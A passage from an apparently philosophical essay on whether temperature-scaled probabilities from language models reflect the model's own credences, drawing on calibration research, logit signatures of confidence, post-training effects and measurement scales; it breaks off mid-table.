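*Using cognitive models to combine probability estimates* treats aggregation as a problem in cognitive modelling, where a model of the contributor's mind is meant to explain their stated estimates as behaviour. This is similar to the internal approach, and it has the same problem as the worked example. If different mixtures of belief and distortion predict the same statements and outcomes, a good fit does not establish which mixture is correct.

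### Forecasters who expect a correction

All of these corrections assume that experts will keep talking as they did before, but an expert who knows the rule has a reason to change. Suppose the intelligence unit adopted the multiplier of 2.2 and told its analysts. An analyst who believes 0.75 and wants readers to see 0.75 would have to write 0.62. An analyst who believes 0.9 but had been writing 0.75 out of caution might also write 0.62, so that readers still see 0.75. Once enough analysts adjust, their statements no longer relate to outcomes as they did in the past forecasts used to fit the multiplier. The unit would have to fit a new one, and the analysts could adjust again.

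The analysts whom Mandel and Barnes studied could not react like this, since they had written their last forecast before anyone fitted the curve, so we can only guess how strong the reaction would be. But the link between importance and underconfidence suggests that analysts consider how readers will use their numbers when choosing them, and Mandel and Barnes note that many analysts resist giving numerical probabilities at all. That resistance might grow if an organisation overwrote their numbers. The investor who quietly adjusts his advisers' estimates is in an easier position, because the advisers do not know about the adjustments.

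## The view that the correction uncovers a credence the model already had

On this view, a corrected probability is the model's own because the model's confidence is intact, the output exaggerates it, and dividing the log-odds by 2.12 is part of reading the output. This applies the internal approach from the debate about human experts to a language model. A car's speedometer can exaggerate in a similar way. It works from how fast the wheels turn, and smaller tyres turn more often per mile, so a car fitted with them might show 95 when it is doing 80. A driver who knows about the tyres and divides by 1.19 is reading the dial properly, not making a new estimate of her speed.

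A little algebra makes the argument exact. Let d be some quantity inside the model that is positive when the model leans toward Yes and negative when it leans toward No, and suppose that its size fixes the chance that the model is right:

$$P(\text{right} \mid d) = g(|d|)$$

where g is an increasing function. An analyst can't see d, only the answer-logit difference L = f(d), where f is another increasing function that stretches or squeezes d by the same amount in both directions. The success rate among answers with a given size of L is then

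$$P(\text{right} \mid |L| = \ell) = g\bigl(f^{-1}(\ell)\bigr)$$

which is g(|d|) again. The distortion f has dropped out. Suppose an engineer halves every logit before releasing the model from the opening example. Its 0.95s become 0.81s and its fitted temperature falls from 2.12 to 1.06, but the corrected probability is still 0.80. The raw probability depends on a choice about the last step of the computation and the corrected one does not, which is a good reason to think that the corrected one is closer to whatever the model has inside.

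The argument assumes that an internal quantity d fixes the chance of being right, and that the output distorts d by the same function f on every question. If f were different for history and chemistry, a single correction would mix two scales. The argument must also show that having d amounts to having a credence, since a model might contain d without containing the probability that someone else could work out from it.

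### A test borrowed from neuroscience

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, looked for such a quantity with a method from research on how people and animals make simple perceptual decisions. In the standard model of these decisions, an observer compares two things, such as the contrast of two patches. The true difference Δ is positive if the right-hand patch has more contrast and negative if the left-hand one does. The observer gets only a noisy version of it:

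$$d = \Delta + \varepsilon$$

The sign of d decides the answer, and its size decides how likely that answer is to be right. Since d is hidden, Kumaran and colleagues asked whether the answer-logit difference behaves like an increasing function of it. They tested for four signatures:

- The model chooses an answer more often as the evidence for it grows.
- The answer-logit difference rises with the signed evidence, from negative when the evidence favours one answer to positive when it favours the other.
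- Among questions of equal difficulty, answers with a larger logit difference are more often right.
- As the evidence gets stronger, the size of the logit difference goes up on right answers and down on wrong ones. On a graph the two lines start together and spread apart, a pattern known as the folded-X.

The folded-X is the most demanding of these and looks odd at first, since it means that the model is least sure of its mistakes on the easiest questions. It happens because strong evidence usually puts d far on the correct side of zero. To produce a mistake, the noise has to move d back past zero, and it rarely moves it much further. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average size of d with almost no evidence is 0.80 on right and wrong answers alike. At Δ = 1 it is 1.29 on right answers and 0.53 on wrong ones, and at Δ = 2 it is 2.06 and 0.37.

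A score that measured only how clear a picture is would predict right answers, because clear pictures are easier, and an analyst could calibrate it. But it would also be high when the model got a clear picture wrong, so its line for wrong answers would go up as pictures got clearer.

### What the answer logits do

Kumaran and colleagues used three open models that accept images (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 12B) and a reasoning model, Google's Gemini Flash 3. The perceptual tasks were to identify which of two noise patches had more contrast, which of two circles was larger, and whether a shape was more angular or more round. These models compute the same logits whenever the input image is the same, so the researchers added noise by changing irrelevant details, such as the exact position of a circle, while keeping the evidence the same. Qwen and Gemma 3 were also tested on which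 of two cities had the larger population, which takes memory instead of vision. For Gemini, the researchers cut off the written reasoning at 90% of its length and read the logits there, because the logits saturate once a model has stated its answer.

The table gives the slope of the size of the logit difference against the strength of the evidence. Because the units differ between tasks, the signs of the slopes matter more than their magnitudes.

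| Model and task | Slope on right answers | Slope on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, contrast | +8.08 | −1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, circle size | +7.21 | −3.70 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, cities | +0.30 | −0.15 |
| Gemma 3 12B, contrast | +48.7 | flat |
| Gemma 3 12B, shape | +58.8 | −34.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, cities | +0.68 | −0.59 |
| Gemma 4 12B, contrast | +58.5 | −12.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B, shape | +150.9 | −34.6 |

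Gemini also showed the folded-X pattern on contrast. Gemma 3 was the only exception on these tasks, with a flat line on contrast. Kumaran and colleagues treat this result as neutral because the line neither falls, as the framework predicts, nor rises, as it would if the signal broke the pattern. They excluded Gemma 4's circle judgments because the model was only 50.9% accurate on them.

The city task gives perhaps the most impressive result. Qwen got just 61.8% of 50,000 comparisons right, and the true population ratio poorly predicted its individual choices. The folded-X still appeared, which suggests that the logit difference follows the evidence the model has, not just the evidence the experimenter controls.

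The results give less support to the assumption that the distortion is regular. With difficulty held fixed, each extra unit of logit difference multiplied Qwen's odds of being right by about 62 on contrast, 7.2 on shapes, 4.3 on circles and 1.4 on cities. These figures are not fitted temperatures, and the comparison is rough. Still, if Qwen already has a credence, recovering it seems to require a different correction for each kind of question.

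On the perceptual tasks given to Qwen, fitting a single temperature also made its logit-based confidence well calibrated on 2,000 held-out trials per task. Kumaran and colleagues call this a basic check and stress that it doesn't establish their reading, since a heuristic preference that happens to predict right answers could be just as well calibrated. The folded-X pattern is better evidence, and it appears in the raw logits before any temperature is fitted.

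The pattern did not carry over to more complex images. Qwen and Gemini answered questions about computer-drawn scenes, such as whether a scene contained equal numbers of two kinds of object, while the researchers blurred the pictures to varying degrees. The logit difference still predicted right answers better than blur alone, raising AUROC by 0.029 to 0.072. But on wrong answers it stayed roughly flat in three of the four analyses, and in Qwen's counting task it rose as the pictures got sharper, as the picture-clarity score would.

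Kumaran and colleagues argue that this result can't settle the matter. Blur removes information without favouring one answer, so nobody knows what it should do to d. The model might also use information the experimenter considers irrelevant, ignore relevant information, or combine its evidence badly, and the data don't distinguish these possibilities. That seems right, but it leaves the view without its best evidence in the cases where people most want calibrated confidence, such as medical questions and political forecasts, because no one can write down in advance how the evidence in those cases bears on a model's hidden variable.

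Even a perfect folded-X would leave the step from d to a credence unproven. The probability of being right increases with the size of d, so a signal that carries the probability and a signal that carries only the strength of the evidence produce the same four signatures. Telling them apart takes an experiment that varies the reliability of the evidence separately from its strength. Turning d into a probability also requires knowing how noisy d is and how common easy and hard cases are. Kumaran and colleagues therefore claim only that the logit difference reads out something "sufficient in principle" for computing the probability. This does not establish that the model uses d as a degree of confidence, which the view requires. The main hint of such use in this study is that Qwen tended to withhold answers with a small logit difference when it could abstain.

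### Post-training as the source of the distortion

On this view, raw probabilities are a distorted reading of the model's credence. The suspected cause is usually post-training, which turns a base model that predicts text into an assistant. One common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards the kinds of answers that people prefer.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic provided the early evidence in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Their largest base model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options with letters before the model answered. Replacing an option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse. After RLHF, the models looked very miscalibrated, but dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. In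 a two-way choice, this changes a probability of 0.95 to 0.76.

If the view is right, the same temperature should work across evaluations, as it did for these three. Kadavath and colleagues also point to earlier work in which RLHF models scored about the same on tests of gender bias as a base model run at a lower temperature, so the effect may extend beyond confidence in answers. But they describe the repair as a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways no temperature could fix. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the other standard reference, reports that post-training improved GPT-4's factuality scores but harmed the pre-trained model's good calibration.

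There is a simple reason why RLHF could act like a temperature. In the textbook version, training balances reward against drift from the base model, and the best compromise gives each answer y the probability

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where r is the reward and β sets the penalty for drift. Suppose the reward rises with the base model's own log-probability, so that r(y) = c ln p_base(y) plus a constant. Then

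$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y)^{\,1 + c/\beta}$$

and dividing the new logits by 1 + c/β gives back the base model's probabilities exactly. A repair temperature of 2.5 corresponds to c/β = 1.5. If the reward also depends on things that the base model's probabilities do not reflect, such as a newly learned fact or a taste for assertive wording, no single temperature will undo the change. So the idealized case supports the view, but real training probably only approximates it.

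### Why base models start out calibrated

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked whether base models are also calibrated about the meaning of free-form answers, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. For each question they sampled 50 answers at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments on models from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, and the small models did about as well as the large ones.

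Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on log loss. Suppose that when a model puts 70% on its favourite answer, it is right 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from the favourite in those cases would lower the loss, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss.

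The rest of the explanation is partly conjecture. A model writes one token at a time, so to shift probability away from all the ways of saying "Paris", it needs some information, before the first word, about how likely it is to give that answer. To test this, the researchers trained a small add-on to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Among Qwen2.5 base models on school mathematics, those whose distributions were easy to predict were also better calibrated. This helps the credence view because it ties calibration to information the model has about its own likely answers. It also gives temperature 1 a special standing for base models, because training scored their probabilities at that setting.

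It doesn't follow that base models have one credence per question. When they reasoned in writing before answering mathematics problems, they became underconfident. On the school problems the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the 50 replies was well below 100%. The same weights therefore need no correction when the model answers at once and a sharpening correction when it reasons first. Nakkiran and colleagues also expect base models to be miscalibrated on questions about popular misconceptions, where text like the training data is a poor guide to the truth. (Kadavath's team did find good calibration on one such set, though with lettered options in view.)

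Post-training did harm calibration in these experiments, and the type of training mattered. The researchers compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained to imitate good answers, a method that still minimizes log loss, were better calibrated. A version that then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was significantly miscalibrated. However, *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024), a study of models that answer questions about images, reports that fine-tuning improved calibration on more datasets than it harmed.

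### Restoring calibration without an answer key

If post-training only rescales the base model's confidence, it should be possible to undo the rescaling by comparing the two models. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*. They chose the temperature that brought a post-trained model's probabilities closest to its base model's, without using any correct answers. Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, this reduced the average expected calibration error of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 0.237 to 0.086. A temperature fitted to the few known answers available reduced it to 0.097.

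The method works at several stages of post-training. A version of Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.149 on medical questions after imitation training, 0.251 after DPO and 0.252 after a further round of reinforcement learning. The borrowed temperature reduced these to 0.046, 0.054 and 0.060.

Luo and colleagues had to leave out every question on which the two models gave different answers. Suppose the base model gives Yes a probability of 0.30 and its successor favours Yes. No temperature can take the successor's probability for Yes below 0.50, so temperature scaling cannot recover the base model's credence on that question. The closest match is an infinite temperature, and enough questions like this make the fitted temperature far too high.

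Other work casts doubt on the idea that there is a single scale to restore. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) observe that RLHF harms calibration to varying degrees, so they predict a separate temperature for each token. They report improvements of 10% to 50% over earlier methods. A correction that varies can still recover a credence the model already had, if we know how the error varies. But the more the correction depends on the content of the question, the more it seems to add a new judgment instead of recovering the model's own.

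Stated confidence is a harder case. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) fits a temperature of about 47.9 to the percentages that a model trained with reinforcement learning gives on medical exam questions. This changes a stated 95% to 51.5% and puts all the model's figures between 50% and 62%. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), temperature scaling cut the ECE of GPT-5-mini's stated confidence from 0.624 to 0.351 on one set of emotion ratings of texts, and Platt scaling cut it to 0.005.

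The Brier score after Platt scaling was 0.130, which makes the correction look less successful than the second figure does. The other results imply that GPT-5-mini was right about 15% of the time, and a forecaster who said 15% for every text would score about the same. The correction therefore seems to have replaced the model's percentages with something close to its average success rate, rather than uncovered credences it already had. A defender of the view can answer that the model's credences should be read from its answer logits instead of its stated percentages. Recent work cited by Kumaran and colleagues gives this some support, since it suggests that stated confidence and answer logits are separate signals. But the view would then cover only models whose logits an analyst can see.

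### The base model's credence or its successor's

Suppose that temperature scaling turned a post-trained model's 0.95 back into the base model's 0.80. A critic could still object that 0.80 was the base model's credence. The post-trained model has different weights, and perhaps post-training made it more confident. If someone comes back from a self-assurance course 95% sure of things she used to doubt, her old diary shows what she believed before the course, but not that she secretly still believes it.

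The best reply draws on the models' internal states. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training by converting the state of each layer into probabilities for the answer options. When the two models gave the same answer, these probabilities stayed close through the layers, although the post-trained model was overconfident at the end. This is roughly what we would expect if post-training had left the judgment unchanged and increased the confidence. When the two models gave different answers, their probabilities were close in the early layers and then diverged sharply at a middle layer.

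The reply therefore holds for questions on which the base model and its successor agree, but not where they disagree. In those cases the successor's conclusion is its own, and Luo and colleagues regard matching its confidence to the base model's as counterproductive. The idea that post-training only scales up confidence is also too simple. In Qwen2.5-14B, extreme confidence after post-training accompanied an abnormal pattern in how the favoured answer's logit was spread over the later layers, so the change goes deeper than a final scaling. The successor may be more confident throughout its computation.

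GPT-4o's base model is not public, so in the 2025 experiments Luo and colleagues set GPT-4o's temperature using three small base models from other companies. With each of them, GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions fell from 0.212 to between 0.070 and 0.080. Gemma-3-12B supplied the best temperature of the three, even though GPT-4o did not inherit its beliefs from Gemma-3-12B. A temperature is a single number, and another model can supply a good one if it is about as confident, on the answers they share, as GPT-4o should be. Successfully recalibrating a model with its own base model is therefore also weak evidence that it inherited the base model's beliefs.

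A defender can accept this and reply that a driver may also check her speedometer against a friend's car. The friend's car supplies the scale, but the speed is still her own. That is fair, but it means that the correction's success doesn't help show that the model already had a credence. For GPT-4o, someone would have to show that separately, with a test such as the folded-X.

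## The view that the model and the correction together are a new forecaster

On this view, the corrected probability comes from a new forecaster made up of the model and the correction. If the model gives 0.95 and a correction based on its past answers lowers that to 0.80, the two together forecast 0.80, even if neither believes it. This would explain how a correction can succeed without recovering anything the model believed. GPT-4o, for example, became better calibrated with a temperature that researchers set by comparing it with another company's model. An investigator who takes the external approach to a human expert also adjusts the expert's stated probability, but he ends up believing the result himself.

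### The well-calibrated counterpart

In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld discussed a forecaster's "well-calibrated counterpart", a second forecaster built from the first one's record. Whenever the original forecaster gives a probability p, the counterpart gives r(p), the share of the original's forecasts of p that came true. In the opening example, the model's counterpart gives 0.80 when the model gives 0.95, and 0.60 when the model gives 0.70.

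The counterpart is the better guide to action, a result that the statistician Mark Schervish circulated in 1983 and published in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). The reason takes one line of algebra. Let u(a, 1) be the payoff from action a if the forecast event happens and u(a, 0) the payoff if it doesn't. Over all the cases in which the original said p, action a earns on average

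$$r(p)\,u(a,1) + \bigl(1 - r(p)\bigr)\,u(a,0)$$

Someone who trusts the counterpart chooses the action that maximizes this quantity, so no other fixed response to "p" would have earned more. Suppose a ticket costs $90 and pays $100 if the model's answer is right. Someone who trusts the 0.95s buys 1,000 tickets for $90,000 and collects $80,000, while someone who trusts the counterpart buys none. Both would buy at $75, and neither would at $97. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that the regret from acting on a series of forecasts, here $10 per ticket, equals their calibration score under the scoring rule that the decision generates.

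This comparison relies on hindsight, because the counterpart is built from the same record used to score it. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, show how to improve forecasts using only past data, by replacing each forecast with how often the event occurred on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same forecast. In the long run this lowers the Brier score by at least the original's calibration score, whatever the outcomes. They describe the result as "a new forecasting procedure". *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) also distinguishes an external forecaster, such as a machine learning model, from a learner who "produces its own forecast based on it".

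Foster and Hart's analysis also separates the model's contribution from that of the record. They split the Brier score into a refinement score, which depends on how well the forecaster sorts cases into groups, and a calibration score, which depends on the labels the groups carry. Over the 2,000 questions in the running example, the model's Brier score of 0.216 consists of a refinement score of 0.200 and a calibration score of 0.016. Correction replaces the model's labels with labels from the record, which removes the 0.016 and leaves the 0.200 unchanged. Foster and Hart locate expertise in the sorting, which here comes from the model, partly because a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can use a randomized procedure that guarantees calibration.

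The recipe uses only statements and outcomes, so it doesn't require the original forecaster to have credences. The new-forecaster view is therefore true of any correction that works, but for the same reason the recipe can't rule out that 0.80 was the model's credence all along.

Dawid's proof in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent Bayesian expects to be well calibrated gives the view a little more support. Before the outcomes arrive, such a forecaster expects that recalibration would leave her probabilities unchanged in the long run. If it changes her 0.95 to 0.80, the new number is not her opinion. She may adopt 0.80 once she sees her record, but then she has changed her mind. A language model with fixed weights isn't given that record. However, its probabilities may also be too incoherent for the theorem to apply.

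### A setting outside the weights

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask what justifies the common practice of ascribing credences to language models. They think it plausible that such credences exist but find the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt that the usual techniques would detect these credences, partly for reasons to do with temperature.

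Some argue that if a language model has credences, its weights must encode them. But a count of the answers to a repeated question also depends on the sampling temperature, which the user sets. A model with an answer-logit difference of 2.944 says Yes in about 95 of 100 trials at a temperature of 1, in about 81 at a temperature of 2, and in nearly all of them at 0.5. The weights don't change with the temperature, so any credence they encode doesn't either, and the count can't be a reliable sign of it. The sampling method also affects the count. With top-p sampling, software draws only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose total probability exceeds p, and a p close to 0 makes almost any model appear confident.

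This argument concerns sampling temperature, which the user chooses. We can extend it to fitted corrections by replacing the user's choice with the answer key, which is also outside the model. Suppose that on Monday a model assigns 0.95 to each of 1,000 predictions about the coming month. The corrected probability will be 0.80 if 800 of them come true and 0.90 if 900 do. The model's weights on Monday are the same in both cases, and so are any credences they encode, so the corrected probability can't be identical to the model's credence on Monday.

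The corrected probability could still be a good estimate of the model's underlying credence. Manufacturers set a medical thermometer's scale using reference points outside the patient, but the thermometer still measures the patient's temperature. Someone who believes in an underlying credence can similarly treat the outcomes as evidence of how the model's outputs relate to what it believes. The extended argument therefore needs the further premise that the outcomes carry information about the world and not about the model's scale.

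A defender who rejects that premise has to assume, as with human experts, that the model's beliefs are calibrated even though its outputs are not. This assumption seems strained for forecasts. Suppose 900 of the predictions would have come true, but an unexpected bank failure on the 20th made 100 of them false. The fitted temperature would rise from 1.34 to 2.12, but it would be odd to conclude that the model had been less sure on Monday than we thought. The assumption is easier to accept for settled facts, such as the dates of battles, because later events can't change them.

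### Two analysts and one model

Suppose two analysts correct the same model. One fits a temperature on history questions, where answers the model gives 0.95 are right 80% of the time, and gets 2.12. The other uses chemistry questions, where such answers are right 90% of the time, and gets 1.34. The model then assigns 0.95 to an answer about who discovered oxygen, which belongs to both subjects. The first analyst corrects this to 0.80 and the second to 0.90. The model can't have both credences in the same answer, and nothing in its weights is a reason to prefer either number. There is no conflict if each number belongs to a different forecaster, made up of the model and one analyst's correction.

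The example is invented, but Qwen's results on different tasks showed that such variation is realistic. A single analyst can also fill both roles at different times. Foster and Hart point out that the success rate behind a given forecast may drift, so the hindsight correction depends on the day one computes it.

Analysts who share a calibration set can still fit different temperatures if they choose different losses. Suppose a model assigns 0.99 to half of its answers and 0.70 to the other half, and that 80% of the first group and 70% of the second are right. Any temperature that lowers the first group's probability to 0.80 also lowers the second group's below 0.70, so the fitted temperature depends on how the analyst's loss weights the two errors.

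| The analyst minimizes | Fitted temperature | Raw 0.99 becomes | Raw 0.70 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 3.31 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Log loss | 2.98 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Brier score | 2.75 | 0.84 | 0.58 |

This disagreement is less serious than it looks, because it comes from the inflexibility of temperature scaling. A more flexible correction could give 0.80 and 0.70, which would satisfy all three measures. *Proper Calibeating* shows more generally that as a forecaster's calibration score under the Brier rule approaches zero, so does its calibration score under every other bounded proper scoring rule (a class that excludes log loss). Comparisons between forecasters can still depend on the scoring rule. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of which is at least as good as the other under the Brier rule but not under another proper rule. An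 analyst comparing two calibrated corrections may therefore still need to say what the forecasts are for.

The calibration set is the harder problem, because two analysts who use different sets can fit different temperatures to the same model. Both temperatures could still be imperfect measurements of one value, just as two bathroom scales can show 70 and 72 kilograms for the same person. This would be true if the analysts had drawn their questions at random from a common pool. With 200 answers at 0.95 each, a true success rate of 80% could easily appear as 77% to one analyst and 83% to the other, which gives temperatures of about 2.4 and 1.9. That gap would be sampling error and would shrink as they collected more answers.

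More data wouldn't shrink the gap between history and chemistry; it would only make each analyst surer of a different number. To keep the reply, a defender has to say which questions should be used to measure the model's credence about oxygen. Using all questions would give a blend that depends on how many of each kind someone happened to write. Using questions as similar as possible to the one about oxygen sounds better, but the narrowest such set contains only that question, and its success rate is 0 or 1. The procedure would then measure whether the answer is right, which is not what anyone meant by the model's credence.

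The argument doesn't rule out a defender's claim that the model has a credence of, for example, 0.85 and that both analysts missed it. But the defender needs evidence about the credence that doesn't come from success rates, just as someone who doubts a bathroom scale can check it by weighing things another way. *Calibration and the Expert Problem* extends the dependence on the observer further, suggesting that even refinement, the quality of the sorting, has no useful definition apart from a particular decision maker.

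### Whether temperature 1 is the model's own

If the weights must determine a credence, that credence might be the raw probability. Keeling and Street consider a repair of this sort. A temperature of 1 is not arbitrary, because developers typically use it in training, where they repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the probabilities produced at that setting. Top-p sampling with p = 1 is not arbitrary either, since it draws tokens with the probabilities the model gives them. On this account, the model's credence in the opening example would be 0.95, and 0.80 would belong to something else.

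Keeling and Street accept that the repair removes the distortion, but they still see no positive reason to think that a count of answers reveals a credence. Reading the token probabilities directly has its own difficulty, since these are probabilities of words and a credence concerns a proposition. They try several rules for getting from one to the other, using the question of whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*:

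- The credence is the probability of "Yes". This leaves out "sure" and "absolutely", which mean the same.
- The credence is the total probability of all the affirmative words. But models also give some probability to irrelevant words such as "triangle", so the totals for yes and no don't add up to 1.
- The credence is the affirmative total divided by the affirmative and negative totals together. This ignores "probably" and "unsure", which express real attitudes to the proposition, and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably".

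Rephrasing the question also changes the probabilities, even when the meaning stays the same.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend the last of these rules. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and define

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

where as(p) is the total probability of all the ways to assent and ds(p) the total for all the ways to dissent. They leave out phrases such as "I am quite sure that p" on purpose. A speaker should sound certain only when her credence is high, and we can't check whether a model meets that standard if its sounding certain is part of how we define its credence. This is a good answer to the worry about "probably". It also limits the definition to what they call revealed belief, so it fails for a model that can lie.

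Hofweber and colleagues never mention temperature, but their formula gives 0.95 or 0.80 for the same model depending on what it is set to. They want to derive credences from the model's "own assignment of probabilities", which suggests a temperature of 1. They also avoid restricting the model to answering yes or no, because constraining and rescaling its output "slightly changes the model". By that standard, dividing every logit by 2.12 would change it much more. But the standard is hard to apply. Their own shortcut divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", which gives the same number the constrained model would output for the same prompt. If the result still counts as the model's credence, temperature scaling can't be ruled out just because it does arithmetic on the model's output.

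Their formula also leaves open whether to apply a correction before or after adding up the probabilities of equivalent answers. Suppose a model gives 0.095 to each of ten ways of saying yes and 0.05 to a single way of saying no, so its credence in yes is 0.95. At a temperature of 2, dividing the log-odds of that credence gives 0.81. Dividing the token logits first and then adding up the answers gives 0.93, because the higher temperature favours the answer with more phrasings. The number from this second method therefore partly reflects how many synonyms English has for "yes".

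*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) poses a more serious challenge to temperature 1, though it isn't about temperature as such. It argues that different stages of training and different uses call for different output distributions. Take a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model continuing ordinary text should say "heads" as often as such text does, which may not be 60% of the time. A model asked to predict the toss should always say "heads", because that is right 60% of the time, while saying "heads" at random 60% of the time is right only 52% of the time. A model asked for the probability should say "60%". So a model asked for a prediction could know everything about the coin and still, at temperature 1, correctly put nearly all its probability on "heads".

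Small changes in wording can change which task a model is doing. After "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should match how often "are" follows that phrase in text. If a prompt instead asks which word is most likely to come next, and "are" is the most common continuation, its probability should be close to 1.

Pretraining makes temperature 1 special in that the probabilities at that setting are good estimates of what people write, which can differ from what is true. Wagner and Abend cite the finding that language models lean toward describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Reward-based training scores single responses, so the reward is highest when all the probability is on the best one, though the usual penalty for drift from the base model limits this concentration. After this training, the probabilities at temperature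 1 accurately describe how often the model will give an answer, but not necessarily how strongly it believes that answer.

Wagner and Abend probably go too far in concluding that the overconfidence researchers describe is largely a "category error" because, in their view, nobody should have expected the two distributions to match. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated when they answered questions directly, so in practice a model's probability of giving an answer can match the chance that the answer is right. Post-trained models' raw probabilities also often help to separate right answers from wrong ones. If these models had switched entirely to giving their best guess, those probabilities would all be near 1 and would hardly help.

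The case for treating probabilities at temperature 1 as credences is therefore strongest for base models. But Hofweber and colleagues argue that base models generally have no beliefs. On their account, a belief is a state that is defective if it is false, and a base model's internal states serve only to predict text. Models trained to be truthful may have beliefs, but their probabilities at temperature 1 are the hardest to defend as credences.

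If a post-trained model's probability of 0.95 partly reflects a tendency to commit to its best guess, a temperature fitted to the record of its past answers converts that tendency into a success rate. The success rate comes from that record, which supports the view that the model and the correction together are a new forecaster. The exception is when post-training sharpened the base model's probabilities evenly, because dividing the logits by a constant then undoes the sharpening.

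Wagner and Abend propose having the model include a probability in its answer. The abstract of the conference version, *Position*, calls this "the only theoretically sound method", while the May 2026 version makes an exception for a separate probability estimator with dedicated training. Wagner and Abend concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, though less so than token probabilities, and an analyst who corrects them faces the same question of whether the result is still the model's probability. Keeling and Street add that a stated probability is a random draw. A model that outputs 95% might have output 93% or 97% on another try, so at best its credence is reflected in the spread of its answers across tries.

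### Measuring a credence and eliciting a useful number

Some researchers may not care whether the number is a credence. Keeling and Street consider the suggestion that talk of a model's confidence is shorthand for probabilities that one can elicit from it and engineer to be useful. An engineer who wants to warn readers about unreliable answers needs probabilities that match success rates, whether or not the model believes them. A fitted temperature serves this purpose well, but it guarantees very little about what the model believes, because the analyst chose it to produce that match.

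Keeling and Street reject the suggestion as an account of what researchers generally mean, because many researchers say they want honest models. Honesty in this literature includes both giving accurate information and being truthful about one's own internal state. Honesty researchers warn that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person. That warning makes sense only if the probabilities a model produces can differ from the confidence it has. This is evidence about what researchers are trying to measure, and Keeling and Street do not treat it as evidence that the credences exist.

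The difference matters when an assistant reports a corrected number in the first person. Suppose the model from the opening example really has a credence of 0.95, and an assistant built on it tells users "I'm 80% sure". That is good guidance on how far to rely on the answer, but it misstates the model's credence. If the assistant said "I'm 95% sure", it would describe the model correctly, and users would rely on the answer too much. It could instead say "answers like this one are right about 80% of the time", which is accurate whatever the model believes, as long as the new question resembles the ones in the calibration set.

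A perfect calibration score doesn't show whether a report is honest or only useful. The difference hardly matters for deciding which answers to send to a human reviewer, but it matters more for finding out whether a model's reports conceal its uncertainty. A correction fitted to outcomes can make the probabilities reliable while the model's reports about itself remain as misleading as before.

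## The view that only the ordering of confidence belongs to the model

A correction that turns 0.95 into 0.80 and 0.70 into 0.60 doesn't change how the answers rank. On the third view, that ranking is all the model has, and 0.95 and 0.80 are two ways of numbering the same place in it. Neither number is the model's credence, so there is no hidden credence for a correction to uncover. The four signatures that Kumaran and colleagues found in answer logits are no evidence against this view, since they would appear whether the logits encoded a probability or an increasing function of it.

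On this view, oddly, a model can't be overconfident. Overconfidence is a mismatch between a number and a success rate, and the view treats the number as only a label. The raw labels can still mislead anyone who reads them as probabilities, but calibration is then a property of the labels rather than the model. Discrimination still belongs to the model because it depends only on order.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

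Suppose three runners start a race at 10:00 and finish at 10:20, 10:25 and 10:40. We can measure their performance in three ways.

- Their places are first, second and third. This is an ordinal scale, where only the order means anything, and 1, 7 and 50 would do as well as 1, 2 and 3.
- Their finishing times on the clock form an interval scale. The second gap is three times the first, even if the clock is an hour fast. But it makes no sense to call 10:40 "twice" 10:20.
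- Their running times are 20, 25 and 40 minutes. This is a ratio scale, because zero means no time at all. The last runner took twice as long as the winner, whether we count in minutes or seconds.

An ordinal scale allows any increasing transformation of its numbers, an interval scale allows only changes from x to αx + β, and a ratio scale allows only changes from x to αx, where α > 0.

On the third view, a model's confidence is only a ranking, like the runners' places. Suppose a model answers three yes-or-no questions with raw probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.80. The temperature of 2.12 from the running example changes these to 0.90, 0.74 and 0.66 without changing their order.

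| Statement | Raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
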